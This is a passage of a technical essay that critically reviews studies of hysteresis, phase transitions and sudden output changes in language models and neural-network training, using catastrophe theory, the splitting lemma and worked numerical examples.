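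The theory also suggests that a model could learn more facts from fewer biographies, because each would appear more often in the same share of the data. Removing half the biographies from the larger model's data raised its recall of the full set from almost nothing to 37%. Keeping 56% raised it to 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it at almost nothing.

Because the total loss has a single minimum, the theory predicts no lasting hysteresis. To test this, an experimenter could train a model at a share of 40% until it has learned the biographies, then lower the share to 20% and continue training. The model should eventually forget them. If it still retained them after very long training, some barrier missing from the capacity argument would have to be preserving them.

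## Sudden changes of output under small changes of prompt, context or temperature

An experimenter can test a trained network for hysteresis without retraining it, by changing the prompt or sampling temperature and then changing it back. A single pass through the network can't show hysteresis, because the weights are fixed and each input produces one set of scores. Restoring the input therefore restores the scores, apart from tiny rounding differences. The output can change very steeply with the input, but it doesn't depend on earlier inputs. Hysteresis is possible only when the network reads its own earlier output.

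### How a small change flips an answer

Suppose that a network has to answer yes or no, and that the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by $\Delta$. With only these two tokens to choose from, the probability of "yes" at temperature $T$ is

$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

If a small change in the prompt moves $\Delta$ from 0.01 to $-0.01$, this probability falls from 50.25% to 49.75% at $T=1$. At $T=0.001$ it falls from 99.995% to 0.005%. At zero temperature, where the model always picks the token with the highest score, the probability falls from 100% to 0%. The output flips where the two scores cross, and it flips back at the same point when the change is reversed. This resembles the Maxwell convention, under which a system always occupies its deepest minimum.

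Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, looked for such sudden changes automatically. They collected outputs at neighbouring values of a control variable and estimated how well an ideal classifier could tell the outputs below a given value from those above it. With the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" and different whole numbers in place of T, the output of Mistral-7B-Instruct changed sharply at 42, where the correct answer changes. Versions of Mistral and Llama 3 without instruction training showed no jump, and neither did the Pythia models.

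When the whole prompt was a single number, the output of every Pythia model showed another jump between 2020 and 2021, probably unrelated to what the numbers mean. Arnold and colleagues suspect the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, because it encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token but 2021 and the numbers just above it as two. A small change in the prompt can therefore cause a large change in the network's input. Since no whole number lies between 2020 and 2021, finer sampling can't show whether the curve is steep or discontinuous.

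### Generation adds a state

When a network writes a longer text, each new token joins the context and affects the choice of the next one, so the context is a state variable. The model itself keeps nothing between calls, as *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A conversation seems continuous because the chat program resends the earlier messages with each new one, so deleting the conversation resets the system.

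Bouchaud's crowd of imitators shows how this feedback could produce hysteresis. Suppose that a model writes each sentence in either a formal style ($+1$) or a casual one ($-1$). An instruction pushes towards the formal style with strength $F$, and the average style $m$ of the sentences still in the context pushes with strength $J$. If the expected style of the next sentence is $\tanh(F+Jm)$ and the context is long, the style settles in the same way as the crowd's average answer. When $J$ is below 1, the style follows the instruction. When $J$ is above 1, a casual text stays mostly casual after $F$ turns positive, until $F$ passes a threshold, and the same happens in reverse for a formal text. This happens even though the expected style of each sentence is a smooth function of the context. In a short context, random variation would soon change the style. This is only an illustration, and $J$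 would have to be measured for a real model.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) provides some evidence that earlier replies affect later ones. Across three models and six datasets, refusals carried over most strongly and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) least. The effect disappeared when conversations were incoherent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like the open models.

But carry-over alone doesn't imply hysteresis. Suppose there are two kinds of reply, and each reply has an 80% chance of being the same kind as the previous one. The correlation between the first reply and the one ten replies later is only 0.006, so the conversation has no lasting second state.

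The outcome of a text can also become settled within a few tokens. *Blink of an eye* (2025) calls these stretches critical windows. They can't occur at zero temperature, where only one text is possible, or at infinite temperature, where every token is random. Between these extremes, lowering the temperature can make the change sharper, but it also makes a switch to another outcome less likely. In tests on 400 mathematics problems, the relationship between temperature and critical windows differed among three models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

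### What temperature does to a text

The temperature $T$ divides every token's score. If one token is four times as probable as another at $T=1$, it is 16 times as probable at $T=0.5$ and twice as probable at $T=2$. Physicists apply the same formula to whole configurations of a system in thermal equilibrium, but a language model applies it to one token at a time, as Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) stress in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*.

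For example, suppose a language model generates a two-token text whose first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten tokens are equally likely to follow A, but only one can follow B. The most probable text therefore starts with B and has probability 0.4, while each text starting with A has probability 0.06. Cooling a physical system with these probabilities to zero temperature would select the text starting with B, but cooling the language model to zero makes its first token A every time.

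If we define the energy of a text as minus the logarithm of its probability at $T=1$, cooling from $T=1$ to zero raises the average energy from 2.05 to 2.81. In thermal equilibrium, cooling never raises the average energy. Arnold and colleagues found that the average energy of a real language model's output can also rise on cooling. Results about thermal equilibrium therefore don't automatically apply to generated text.

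### Three claims of a temperature transition

In their temperature experiment, Arnold and colleagues gave one prompt to Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and generated 20,480 continuations of ten tokens at each temperature. The output changed fastest near $T=0.02$ and $T=0.5$. They describe three phases: frozen text, sensible text and random text.

They define a phase transition loosely, as any sudden shift in behaviour, and a peak in the rate of change fits that definition. The peak doesn't show a singularity, because every average over ten-token texts is smooth in $T$ at positive temperatures. The peak at 0.02 could come from a single near-tie between two tokens. If the two best tokens differ in score by 0.05, the chance of choosing the second-best rises from 0.7% at $T=0.01$ to 27% at $T=0.05$.

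Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, treated tokens as interacting spins and computed an energy from the products of all pairs of token vectors. Six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each continued passages from Wikipedia for 1,024 tokens. In all six, the text turned into nonsense at about $T=1.2$. They call this a second-order, or continuous, transition because the energy doesn't jump there.

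The energy wouldn't jump in a crossover either, and the length of the texts was kept fixed. The printed formula for the energy also contains an error. The sum of the products over all pairs equals the squared length of the summed vectors, which can't be negative, but the highest reported energy is about $-4$. A missing minus sign would explain this.

In the three smallest models, the energy fell again above $T=1.2$. Sun and Haghighat conclude that only models above about 7 billion parameters can recognise their own nonsense, an ability they count as emergent. But heating also lowers the energy in the two-token example, where no such ability is involved, so the fall is weak evidence for their interpretation.

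Nakaishi and colleagues varied the quantity that corresponds most closely to the size of a physical system, the length of the text. At each setting they generated 10,000 texts with Pythia-160M and replaced every word with its part of speech. If $m$ is the share of proper nouns in a text of length $N$, their main measure is

$$\tau = N\left(\langle m^2\rangle-\langle m\rangle^2\right)$$

This is $N$ times the variance, the usual measure of fluctuations in finite-size scaling. As the texts grew longer, $\tau$ levelled off above about $T=1$ but grew in proportion to $N$ below it. At $T=1$, the correlation between proper nouns fell slowly, by about 37% for each tenfold increase in distance. Nakaishi and colleagues interpret this as a continuous transition with a critical point.

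Growth in proportion to $N$ means that the differences between texts don't average out. At low temperature this happens because what the model happens to write early in a text determines the rest. One text repeats a line about the number of schools in the United States, another repeats something else, and each keeps its own share of proper nouns.

| | Models | Size variable | Temperature of the change | Claimed order |
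|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Pythia-70M | None | 0.02 and 0.5 | None |
| Sun and Haghighat | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | Number of parameters | 1.2 | Second-order |
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and models in five other languages | Text length; also number of parameters | About 1 | Continuous |

Nakaishi and colleagues have the strongest evidence of the three, but it can't establish a strict phase transition in a model with a fixed context window. At any positive temperature, every token has some chance of coming next, so the model will eventually break out of any repetition. As the text grows well beyond the window, its beginning has less and less influence on what follows. This loss of influence may take extremely long at low temperatures, but $\tau$ must eventually level off. A true singularity would require the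 window to grow along with the text.

They also argue that natural language itself is critical, partly because the trained model predicts real text best near $T=1$. But training minimises the prediction error at $T=1$, so the model should predict best there even without a transition.

### Later tests of the temperature transition

*States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) largely confirms an earlier report by Nakaishi and colleagues, but places the transition at about $T=0.8$. It leaves the influence of model size to future work. Bahamondes had reported a transition in GPT-2 at about $T=0.1$, which Nakaishi and colleagues consider a different phenomenon.

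*Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) reports a fuller finite-size test on an artificial language, varying the system size and examining the Binder parameter and critical exponents. Some settings have no transition. Because the language comes from a random grammar rather than a trained network, the paper shows how to do the test but doesn't establish whether trained networks have phase transitions.

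*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (October 2026) examines temperature in a controlled language with a hierarchical structure. It reports correlations that decay as a power of distance but no apparent critical temperature, so slowly decaying correlations are not enough to establish a transition. The change in how $\tau$ grows with text length is better evidence. Repeating that measurement with several context windows would show how much the change depends on the window.

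### Repeating an assertion

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, tested whether repeating a claim often enough makes a model accept it. Each prompt contained a question, $N$ copies of the same asserted answer, and a cue to respond. The network processes the whole prompt in one pass, so removing copies restores the earlier output exactly.

Hu and colleagues proved that the network's internal state at the cue approaches a limit as $N$ grows, assuming an unlimited context window and some regularity conditions. This happens mainly because attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, and each further copy of the same tokens changes that average less. The models also encode distances between tokens by rotating vectors, but the effect of these rotations averages out too. The proof extends this argument from each layer to the next.

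Whether the answer flips depends on the gap $g$ between the score of the asserted answer and that of the original one. A simple curve with the same saturation is

$$g(N)=g_\infty+\frac{g_0-g_\infty}{1+N/10}$$

Suppose the gap starts at $g_0=-3$. If its limit $g_\infty$ is 1, the answer flips after 30 repetitions, but if the limit is $-0.5$, the answer never flips. The answer changes suddenly when the gap, which varies smoothly, crosses zero.

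Hu and colleagues observed both outcomes in six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some answers flipped almost immediately, some flipped only after many repetitions, and others had not changed after 1,000. To predict the outcomes, they estimated the limiting gap from each model's internal activations and checked its sign. At 1,000 repetitions, the average accuracy of these predictions was 80% for changes from a right answer to a wrong one, 82% for changes from wrong to right, and 86% for changes between wrong answers.

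The estimate uses activations from a prompt that already contains the many repetitions, so it isn't a forecast from a short prompt. Accuracy can also be misleading. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 500 repetitions, accuracy on changes from wrong to right was 72%, but the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly ruling out a change, was only 22%.

The proof by Hu and colleagues also seems to imply that, in the limit, the question can affect the output only through the wording of the repeated assertion. The question has a fixed length, so under their assumptions its share of the attention falls to zero in every layer. They describe the limit as dependent on the question but don't discuss this restriction.

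This can take a very large number of repetitions. Suppose a question has 50 tokens, a repeated assertion has 10, and each question token gets 148 times the attention weight of each assertion token (a difference of 5 in the attention scores). The question still has 43% of the weight after 1,000 repetitions, but only 0.7% after 100,000. A model that keeps its original answer after 1,000 repetitions is presumably still using the question, so it may not be near the limit. The experiments show that some answers resist 1,000 repetitions, but not that they would resist any number.

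### A formula for when good output turns bad

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) propose a formula for how much good output a model produces before its output turns bad. They divide possible outputs into regions, such as "the Earth is round" (B, desirable) and "the Earth is flat" (D, undesirable). The vectors $\mathbf B$ and $\mathbf D$ are each the average of the network's internal vectors for six phrases of that kind.

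They then approximate the whole network by one attention head. Let $\mathbf P_i$ be the vectors of the conversation so far, and suppose that the model has added $n$ outputs of type B. The head forms a weighted average of all these vectors, in which an item $\mathbf P$ has the weight $e^{\mathbf P\cdot\mathbf B/T_{\text{eff}}}$. The constant $T_{\text{eff}}$ belongs to the attention mechanism and isn't the sampling temperature. The next output is D if this average has a larger product with $\mathbf D$ than with $\mathbf B$. Solving for $n$ gives

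$$n^*=\frac{\sum_i(\mathbf P_i\cdot\mathbf B-\mathbf P_i\cdot\mathbf D)\,e^{\mathbf P_i\cdot\mathbf B/T_{\text{eff}}}}{(\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf D-\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf B)\,e^{\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf B/T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

rounded up to a whole number, with a minimum of zero. The numerator measures how strongly the conversation favours B, and the denominator measures how far each new B pushes the model towards D.

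Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with $\mathbf B=(0.8,0)$, $\mathbf D=(0.9,0.5)$ and the conversation $\mathbf A,\mathbf C,\mathbf C,\mathbf A$, where $\mathbf A=(0.4,-0.3)$ is a neutral item and $\mathbf C$ is an added item. With $T_{\text{eff}}=1$, the output turns bad after one B if $\mathbf C=(0.2,0.2)$, which points towards D, and after four if $\mathbf C=(-0.2,-0.2)$.

In this simplified model, a delayed change requires $\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf D>\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf B$, which is possible only if $\mathbf D$ is the longer vector. Good output is then not a stable state, because each good output B brings the change closer. A long run of good answers can end abruptly without a bifurcation, much as a network in training can leave a plateau while the loss landscape stays the same. If both kinds of output reinforce themselves, the model has two stable states, and the conversation so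 far determines which one it enters.

The test covered six models with 124 to 410 million parameters and three prompts, not counting a control prompt. Johnson and Huo report that the formula was right in 16 of the 18 cases, while always guessing an immediate change would have been right in 13. That difference is weak evidence, because even if the formula was right in every case where the constant guess was right, an exact paired test would give $p=0.25$. The much smaller $p$-values in the paper come from comparing the formula with a coin toss, which is easier to beat. The 18 cases also aren't independent, because the models come from three families and were tested on the same three prompts.

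The meaning of the figure 16 isn't entirely clear, because Johnson and Huo also give it as the number of cases in which two methods of detecting bad output agreed. They separately report that the formula correctly predicted whether the change was immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, after excluding two borderline ones. Their definition of a bad sentence includes off-topic and degenerate text, which models this small often produce straight away.

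At most five of the 18 cases could test a prediction of anything other than an immediate change. The sample gives some evidence that internal vectors indicate which way a small model's output will go, but very little that the formula correctly times delayed changes. Johnson and Huo had no access to ChatGPT-4o's internal vectors, so for that model they could only point to qualitative similarities with another group's results.

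### Pushing a loop out of its habits

Feedback is easiest to study when a program feeds a model's output back to it many times. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran such loops for 30 steps, mainly with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. At one step he injected between 5 and 400 tokens of text designed to fit the conversation. He grouped the texts by meaning and compared each run with a paired run without the injection.

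When the loop added each reply to a growing transcript, about 40 injected tokens were enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from their twins. This rate levelled off at about 67%. But two undisturbed twins ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because of random sampling, so the injected tokens raised the rate by at most about 32 percentage points.

A different final cluster doesn't show that the injection moved the loop to a new stable state. Kaplanski therefore also counted both the runs that left their original cluster at the injection and were still outside it at the end, and the runs that stayed in the new cluster they had entered. The results depended on how much of the transcript the model could still read.

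| | Last 12,000 characters kept | Whole transcript kept |
|---|---|---|
| Still outside the original cluster | 36% at 400 tokens | About 50% at 400 tokens, 75–80% at 1,500 |
| Still in the cluster entered after the injection | About 16% at 5–400 tokens | About 50% at 1,500 tokens |

With the whole transcript available, the injected text is still in the input at the end, so a lasting change is no more surprising than a lasting response to an instruction that is still there. The limited window is a better test of hysteresis, because the injected text had usually dropped out before the last step, and any remaining effect then had to persist through the model's own writing. The 36% in the table is close to the 35% disagreement between undisturbed twins, although the two figures measure different things, so there is little sign of a second stable state that most loops could enter.

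With the whole transcript available, the share of runs that stayed in their new cluster fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, then rose to 41% at 3,000. This dip came from stopping the loops too early. When Kaplanski ran them for another 50 steps, it shrank by 73% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Repeating one text moved 54–58% of runs out of their original cluster, compared with 74–79% for joining different texts, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that repetition doesn't accumulate like evidence.

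In another kind of loop, each reply replaced the whole context. Almost every injection seemed to switch these loops because the injected text itself became the next state. When Kaplanski showed the model the text without storing it as the state, only 12–32% of the runs switched.

K-means, the method that produced the clusters, divides any collection of points into groups, even if they form a single cloud. A run near a border can therefore change cluster after a small movement, and such a change doesn't establish that the loop has two separate rest states.

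### Hysteresis in agents with an added memory

Developers often add a memory to a language model so that it can act as an agent over many steps. Hysteresis in the whole agent may then come from the memory alone. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, built an agent in which this is plainly the case. A separate program estimates the emotional tone $\hat a_t$ of each turn, updates a stored mood $a_t$, and inserts the mood into the prompt of a model with 7 billion parameters. The rule for the update is

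$$u_{t+1}=\mu u_t+(1-\mu)(\hat a_t-a_t),\qquad a_{t+1}=a_t+u_{t+1}$$

where $u$ is the speed at which the mood changes and $\mu$ is its inertia.

The agent went through a fixed 25-turn dialogue five times for each version of the rule. The dialogue became hostile and then conciliatory. Subaharan measured hysteresis as the area between the falling and recovering parts of the mood curve. This area was zero by construction without a stored mood, 4.36 with a stored mood but no inertia, 6.85 with $\mu=0.8$ and 21.19 with $\mu=0.95$.

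These numbers describe the added program, not the language model, and they reflect a slow response rather than two stable moods. If the tone of the dialogue stays constant, the rule has only one rest state, where the mood equals the tone. If we ignore the mood's effect on the dialogue, swings around this state halve in about 6 turns with $\mu=0.8$ and 27 turns with $\mu=0.95$. The agent with the highest inertia did not recover within the 25 turns, but its swings would have taken longer than that to halve.

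In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) ran a reversal test on an agent. He changed its description of itself from careful to decisive, let it store memories, and then restored the original description while keeping the memories. A second language model scored how decisive the agent's answers to five tasks were. The average score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained ($(5.4-2.0)/(7.0-2.0)=0.68$).

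The restored agent still had memories from the decisive period in its context, so its input differed from the original. The result is evidence that the agent as a whole is path dependent through its memory. It doesn't suggest that the language model would give two different outputs for the same input.

Tallam then ran a larger pilot with gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and measuring how far the meaning of each answer moved from the original agent's answer. For both models, the distance after restoring the description was about 80% of the distance before restoring it. This looks like strong hysteresis, but the distances themselves make the result ambiguous:

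| Distance from the original answer | gpt-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed description, no memory | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Changed description and memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

All three changes moved the answers by similar amounts. If almost any change to the context moves an answer by about 0.15, the ratio will be high even if nothing from the decisive period survives. The memory in this pilot was also a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers, which the agent hadn't built up itself. The original answers were compared only with themselves, so their distance was zero by definition and gave no noise floor.

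Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate an effect of memory from a general sensitivity to context, because it has no condition that restores the description and clears the memory. He plans to add one, but points out that it would send the model the same input as at the start. Any difference would be sampling noise. He also plans a more useful comparison, which replaces the memories with irrelevant text of the same length.

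To test for hysteresis in the model's own writing, an experimenter could use a loop with a limited window and no other memory. They would strengthen an instruction in small steps, waiting at each step until all the text written under the previous one had left the window, and then weaken it in the same way. If the output switched at a higher strength on the way up than on the way down, and the gap remained with longer waits, the model's own text would be maintaining two states. Kaplanski's loops with a limited window come closest to this design, but they received a single disturbance, and a hysteresis test has to both raise and lower the control variable.

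## Can a network with billions of parameters be described by a few variables?

The cusp has one state variable, and GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. That difference alone doesn't rule out a cusp, because near a jump almost all the parameters may be determined by a few combinations of parameters. Whether they are depends on the shape of the loss and on how training moves across it.

### A thousand variables that follow one

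Take the cusp potential and add a variable $y$ that sits in a bowl of its own:

$$V(x,y)=\frac{x^4}{4}-\frac{b x^2}{2}-a x+\frac{y^2}{2}$$

The slope in the $y$ direction is $y$, so $y$ settles at zero for any $a$ and $b$. With $b=3$, $x$ still jumps from $-1$ to 2 when $a$ reaches 2, and it would make the same jump if we added a thousand variables like $y$.

This case is too easy, because $y$ has no effect on $x$. Suppose instead that each of a thousand variables $y_i$ interacts with $x$ with strength $k$:

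$$V=\frac{x^4}{4}-\frac{b x^2}{2}-a x+\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\left(\frac{y_i^2}{2}-k\,x\,y_i\right)$$

At rest, every $y_i$ equals $kx$. Substituting this value leaves a potential in $x$ alone:

$$g(x)=\frac{x^4}{4}-\frac{(b+1000k^2)\,x^2}{2}-a x$$

This is a cusp again, with a larger splitting factor. If $b=0.5$ and $k=0.05$, the new splitting factor is 3, so the jump happens at $a=2$. Without the interaction, it would happen at $a=0.14$. The thousand variables change where the jump happens, but the jump can still be described with one variable.

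In the jump, $x$ moves by 3 and each $y_i$ by only 0.15. Together, the thousand $y_i$ move a distance of 4.7, so most of the movement is in variables that only follow $x$. The direction that becomes flat at the fold combines all 1,001 variables, so nobody could find it by inspecting them one at a time.

The splitting lemma generalises this calculation. Suppose that a smooth potential of $n$ variables has a rest state with zero curvature in $k$ directions and non-zero curvature in all the others. Near that state, a smooth change of coordinates gives the potential the form

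$$V=g(x_1,\dots,x_k;c)\pm y_1^2\pm\dots\pm y_{n-k}^2$$

where $c$ are the control variables. All the signs are positive if the state is a minimum in the curved directions. The proof works as in the example. For fixed values of the $x$ variables, the slope in the curved directions vanishes at exactly one nearby point, and substituting that point removes the $y$ variables from the problem.

The lemma holds only near the rest state and gives no bound on how near. It can be used to find rest states but not speeds, because the change of coordinates distorts distances. In the example, each $y_i$ needs about one unit of time to catch up with $x$, so $x$ alone doesn't determine the fast part of the jump. The fully connected magnet can be reduced to one variable for a different reason. Its energy depends only on the average spin, so the reduction also works far from the critical point.

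### Reduction without a potential

The centre manifold theorem does a similar job for systems without a potential. Consider

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=cx-xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-y+x^2$$

No potential can produce these rates, because the effect of $y$ on the rate of $x$ would have to equal the effect of $x$ on the rate of $y$. Here those effects are $-x$ and $2x$.

At $c=0$, the eigenvalues at the origin are 0 and $-1$. A small deviation in $y$ dies away quickly, while one in $x$ hardly changes. The theorem guarantees a surface through such a rest state, with one dimension for each eigenvalue whose real part is zero. A system that starts on the surface stays on it while it remains near the rest state. If all the other eigenvalues have negative real parts, nearby states approach the surface exponentially fast. Here the surface is a curve, approximately $y=x^2$, and substituting it gives

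$$\frac{dx}{dt}\approx cx-x^3$$

This is the pitchfork. The reduction again holds only locally, because once $c$ exceeds $1/8$ the full system spirals into its new rest states, which a system with one variable cannot do.

Without a potential, the theorem can still show that a rest state loses its stability, but there are no well depths to compare and no barrier heights from which to estimate how long the system will stay in one state.

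### Directions that are always flat

Neural networks have many flat directions in parameter space, along which the loss never changes. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) studied a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 parameters and four attention heads per layer. In each head, two matrices determine which tokens the head attends to, and only their product matters. Multiplying one by any invertible 32×32 matrix and compensating in the other leaves the output unchanged, which gives 1,024 flat directions. Another pair of matrices, which determines what the head passes on, gives 1,024 more. The eight heads contribute at least 16,384 flat directions at a typical minimum.

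These directions stay flat for all values of the control variables, so their flatness isn't a sign of a jump. The splitting lemma still keeps them all as variables of $g$.

One repair is to describe the network by quantities that the symmetry leaves alone. In the network with two weights, this is the product $u=w_1w_2$. With very small steps, $D=w_1^2-w_2^2$ stays constant during training, and

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\sqrt{D^2+4u^2}\;(s-u)$$

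So one variable and one constant replace the two weights. But the loss, $\tfrac12(s-u)^2$, is now a plain bowl, without the saddle that caused the long plateau. In this description, the plateau comes entirely from the square root in front, which is small when both weights are small. Finding a complete set of such quantities is much harder for a large network.

Weight decay is another possible repair, because it selects one point on each line of equivalent minima. In the same network, a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ is smallest for a given $u$ when the weights are equal in size. This removes the symmetry, but the reduced potential is then $\tfrac12(s-u)^2+\mu|u|$, which is not smooth at $u=0$. In Xu's transformer, such a penalty would still leave nearly half of the 16,384 directions flat, because rotating two matrices together doesn't change their size.

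Flat directions that don't come from symmetry raise a different problem. For $k$ directions to become flat at once, all the second derivatives among them have to vanish, which generally takes

$$\frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

control variables. Two flat directions need three, which is why the simplest umbilics have three. Three flat directions need six, which is beyond Thom's list, and a hundred need 5,050. An experimenter who varies only the step size should therefore not see many directions flatten together by chance. If they do, something in the network's structure is causing it, and the standard polynomials don't apply. The local learning coefficient can measure how flat such a point is, but it doesn't give the shape of $g$.

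Weight decay also helps here by adding curvature in every direction, but the network settles very slowly in directions that have no other curvature. With plain gradient descent, a step size of 0.001 and a penalty of $\mu=0.01$, settling takes on the order of 100,000 steps.

### Corners in the loss

The splitting lemma requires a smooth potential. Networks with ReLU units have corners in their loss wherever a unit switches on or off for a training example, and a corner can change how a minimum disappears. For example, let

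$$\frac{dx}{dt}=a-|x|$$

When $a$ is positive, there is a stable rest state at $x=a$ and an unstable one at $x=-a$. As in a fold, they merge as $a$ falls to zero and then vanish. But the rate at which small deviations from the stable state shrink stays at 1 until the two states meet, whereas in a smooth fold it would fall gradually to zero.

Averaging the loss over many examples partly solves this problem. With millions of examples, the loss has many tiny corners and can look smooth over the length of a training step, unless many examples switch the same unit at nearly the same point. Developers can also avoid the problem by using smooth units, such as the GELU units in Xu's transformer, which are a rounded version of ReLU. But replacing the units in an existing ReLU network would produce a different network.

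### Training is not pure descent

The noise from random batches varies with both position and direction in parameter space, so the loss alone doesn't determine the long-run distribution of the parameters. It would if the noise had the same strength everywhere and in all directions, as in the noisy cusp. Researchers can still define an effective potential as minus the logarithm of the long-run distribution. This potential describes only networks that have trained long enough for their starting point not to matter, and researchers must recalculate it for each batch size and step size. It also doesn't show whether the parameters tend to circulate.

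Momentum gives every parameter a velocity, which doubles the number of state variables. But with very small steps, the loss plus a kinetic energy term still falls steadily, and the rest states are the same as without momentum. A fold therefore stays at the same value of the control variable, although the network may overshoot after the jump.

Adaptive methods such as Adam are harder to analyse. They divide each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. These averages depend on the history of training, so they are state variables too, and the enlarged system generally has no potential. The centre manifold theorem can still apply, but only near a rest state, and a network that is still learning may not be near one.

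### Steep directions and flat ones

The splitting lemma discards the steep directions and keeps the flat ones. Early measurements of training seemed to support keeping the steep ones instead. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), Gur-Ari and colleagues reported that the gradient soon lies almost entirely within the few directions of largest curvature, about as many as there are classes in the data. The subspace spanned by these directions changed slowly, so learning might happen mostly within it.

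Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this idea in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained two image classifiers and a small transformer until more than 95% of the gradient's length lay in the steep directions. They then kept only the steep part of each update, recalculating the steep directions at every step. The loss stopped falling and eventually rose slightly. When they instead kept only the small remainder, training went on as well as before. The networks were still far from fully trained when the updates were changed, and one classifier had a training accuracy of about 53%.

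A potential with two variables reproduces this result:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\left(1000x^2+y^2\right)$$

At $x=0.01$ and $y=0.5$, the gradient is $(10,\ 0.5)$, so it points almost entirely along $x$, even though 71% of the remaining loss comes from $y$. Batch noise keeps pushing $x$ slightly away from its minimum, and each step mostly corrects the previous push. Progress comes from the slow movement along $y$. As this explanation predicts, the gradient stopped pointing along the steep directions as soon as Song and colleagues switched to all the training data at every step.

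Learning in the flatter directions is what we would expect from the splitting lemma, but these experiments don't show that only a few of those directions matter. The steep directions also matter. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training that left them out from the start often diverged at larger step sizes.

The evidence is better for a reduction to hundreds of variables. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examines the matrix that describes how a network's final parameters respond to small changes in the initial ones. Training worked when it was restricted to about 300 directions in which such changes shrink, or to about 1,000 in which they grow. When it was restricted to the remaining directions, which training normally leaves almost unchanged, it made no progress until it had about 4,000 of them to use.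 Three hundred variables is far more than the one or two state variables of Thom's catastrophes. Researchers also have to train the network once to find these directions.

### A path with one main direction

In a study of grokking published in February 2026, Xu concludes that a transformer's weights evolve along an essentially one-dimensional path. The transformer was trained on six arithmetic operations modulo 97 and grokked four of them. Xu recorded its attention matrices every 100 steps and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which they varied most. In the runs that grokked, this direction accounted for 68 to 83% of the variance.

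The percentages apply to each attention matrix separately. The network has eight such matrices, which could follow unrelated paths. The analysis also leaves out the other weights.

High percentages are also normal for paths with no structure at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that in a long random walk in very many dimensions, the $k$-th component holds a share

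$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance. The first component therefore holds 61%, and the first two hold 76%. Xu did compare the trajectories with simulated random walks and found that they were more concentrated by at least five standard deviations. The excess is real, but it is an excess over roughly 60%, not over zero.

Even a straight path doesn't prove that the dynamics are low-dimensional. Suppose that a million parameters each drift at their own constant speed, without influencing one another. The network moves in a straight line, and one component holds all the variance. But if something pushes the network off this line, it continues along a parallel line and never returns, so a description with one variable would fail after the first disturbance. In the example with a thousand $y_i$, a disturbed $y_i$ soon goes back to following $x$, so only an intervention can distinguish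 the two cases.

Xu carried out such an intervention by removing, from step 500 onwards, every part of the gradient outside the 16 main directions of an earlier run. None of the 12 networks grokked. This shows that the small movements outside the main directions were necessary. Xu sometimes presents the result as evidence that grokking needs motion along the main directions, but the experiment did not test this, because it left that motion in place. Restricting the gradient to 16 random directions also prevented grokking, so 16 dimensions may be too few.

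Weakening the part of the gradient outside the main directions delayed grokking, by 20 to 25% at the strongest setting short of complete removal. Weakening the part outside 16 random directions had almost no effect. Xu infers that the main directions are special, but the optimiser could also explain the difference. Random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so this control shrinks nearly all of it by the same factor. AdamW largely cancels such a change because it divides by the gradient's recent size.

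*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), also by Xu, reports a different result on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in Dyck it must track how deeply brackets are nested. With the gradient restricted to the learned directions, the SCAN network grokked after about 28,500 steps, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 normally, and the Dyck network after about 4,500 instead of 2,900. A small subspace was therefore enough on these tasks, although training took longer. But Xu had taken the subspace from a complete run with the same initial weights, so it probably already contained much of the route to a solution.

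### Slower recovery before a fold

A reduced description is most useful if it can predict a jump that hasn't happened yet. Bifurcation theory offers one general warning sign, critical slowing down. As a rest state approaches a smooth fold, its curvature falls to zero, so the system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances.

In the standard fold, the curvature at the minimum is $2\sqrt a$, so a small deviation shrinks by a factor of $e$ in a time of $1/(2\sqrt a)$. This time grows as $a$ falls towards zero. With constant weak noise, the variance of the state grows in proportion to this time, and successive measurements become more alike.

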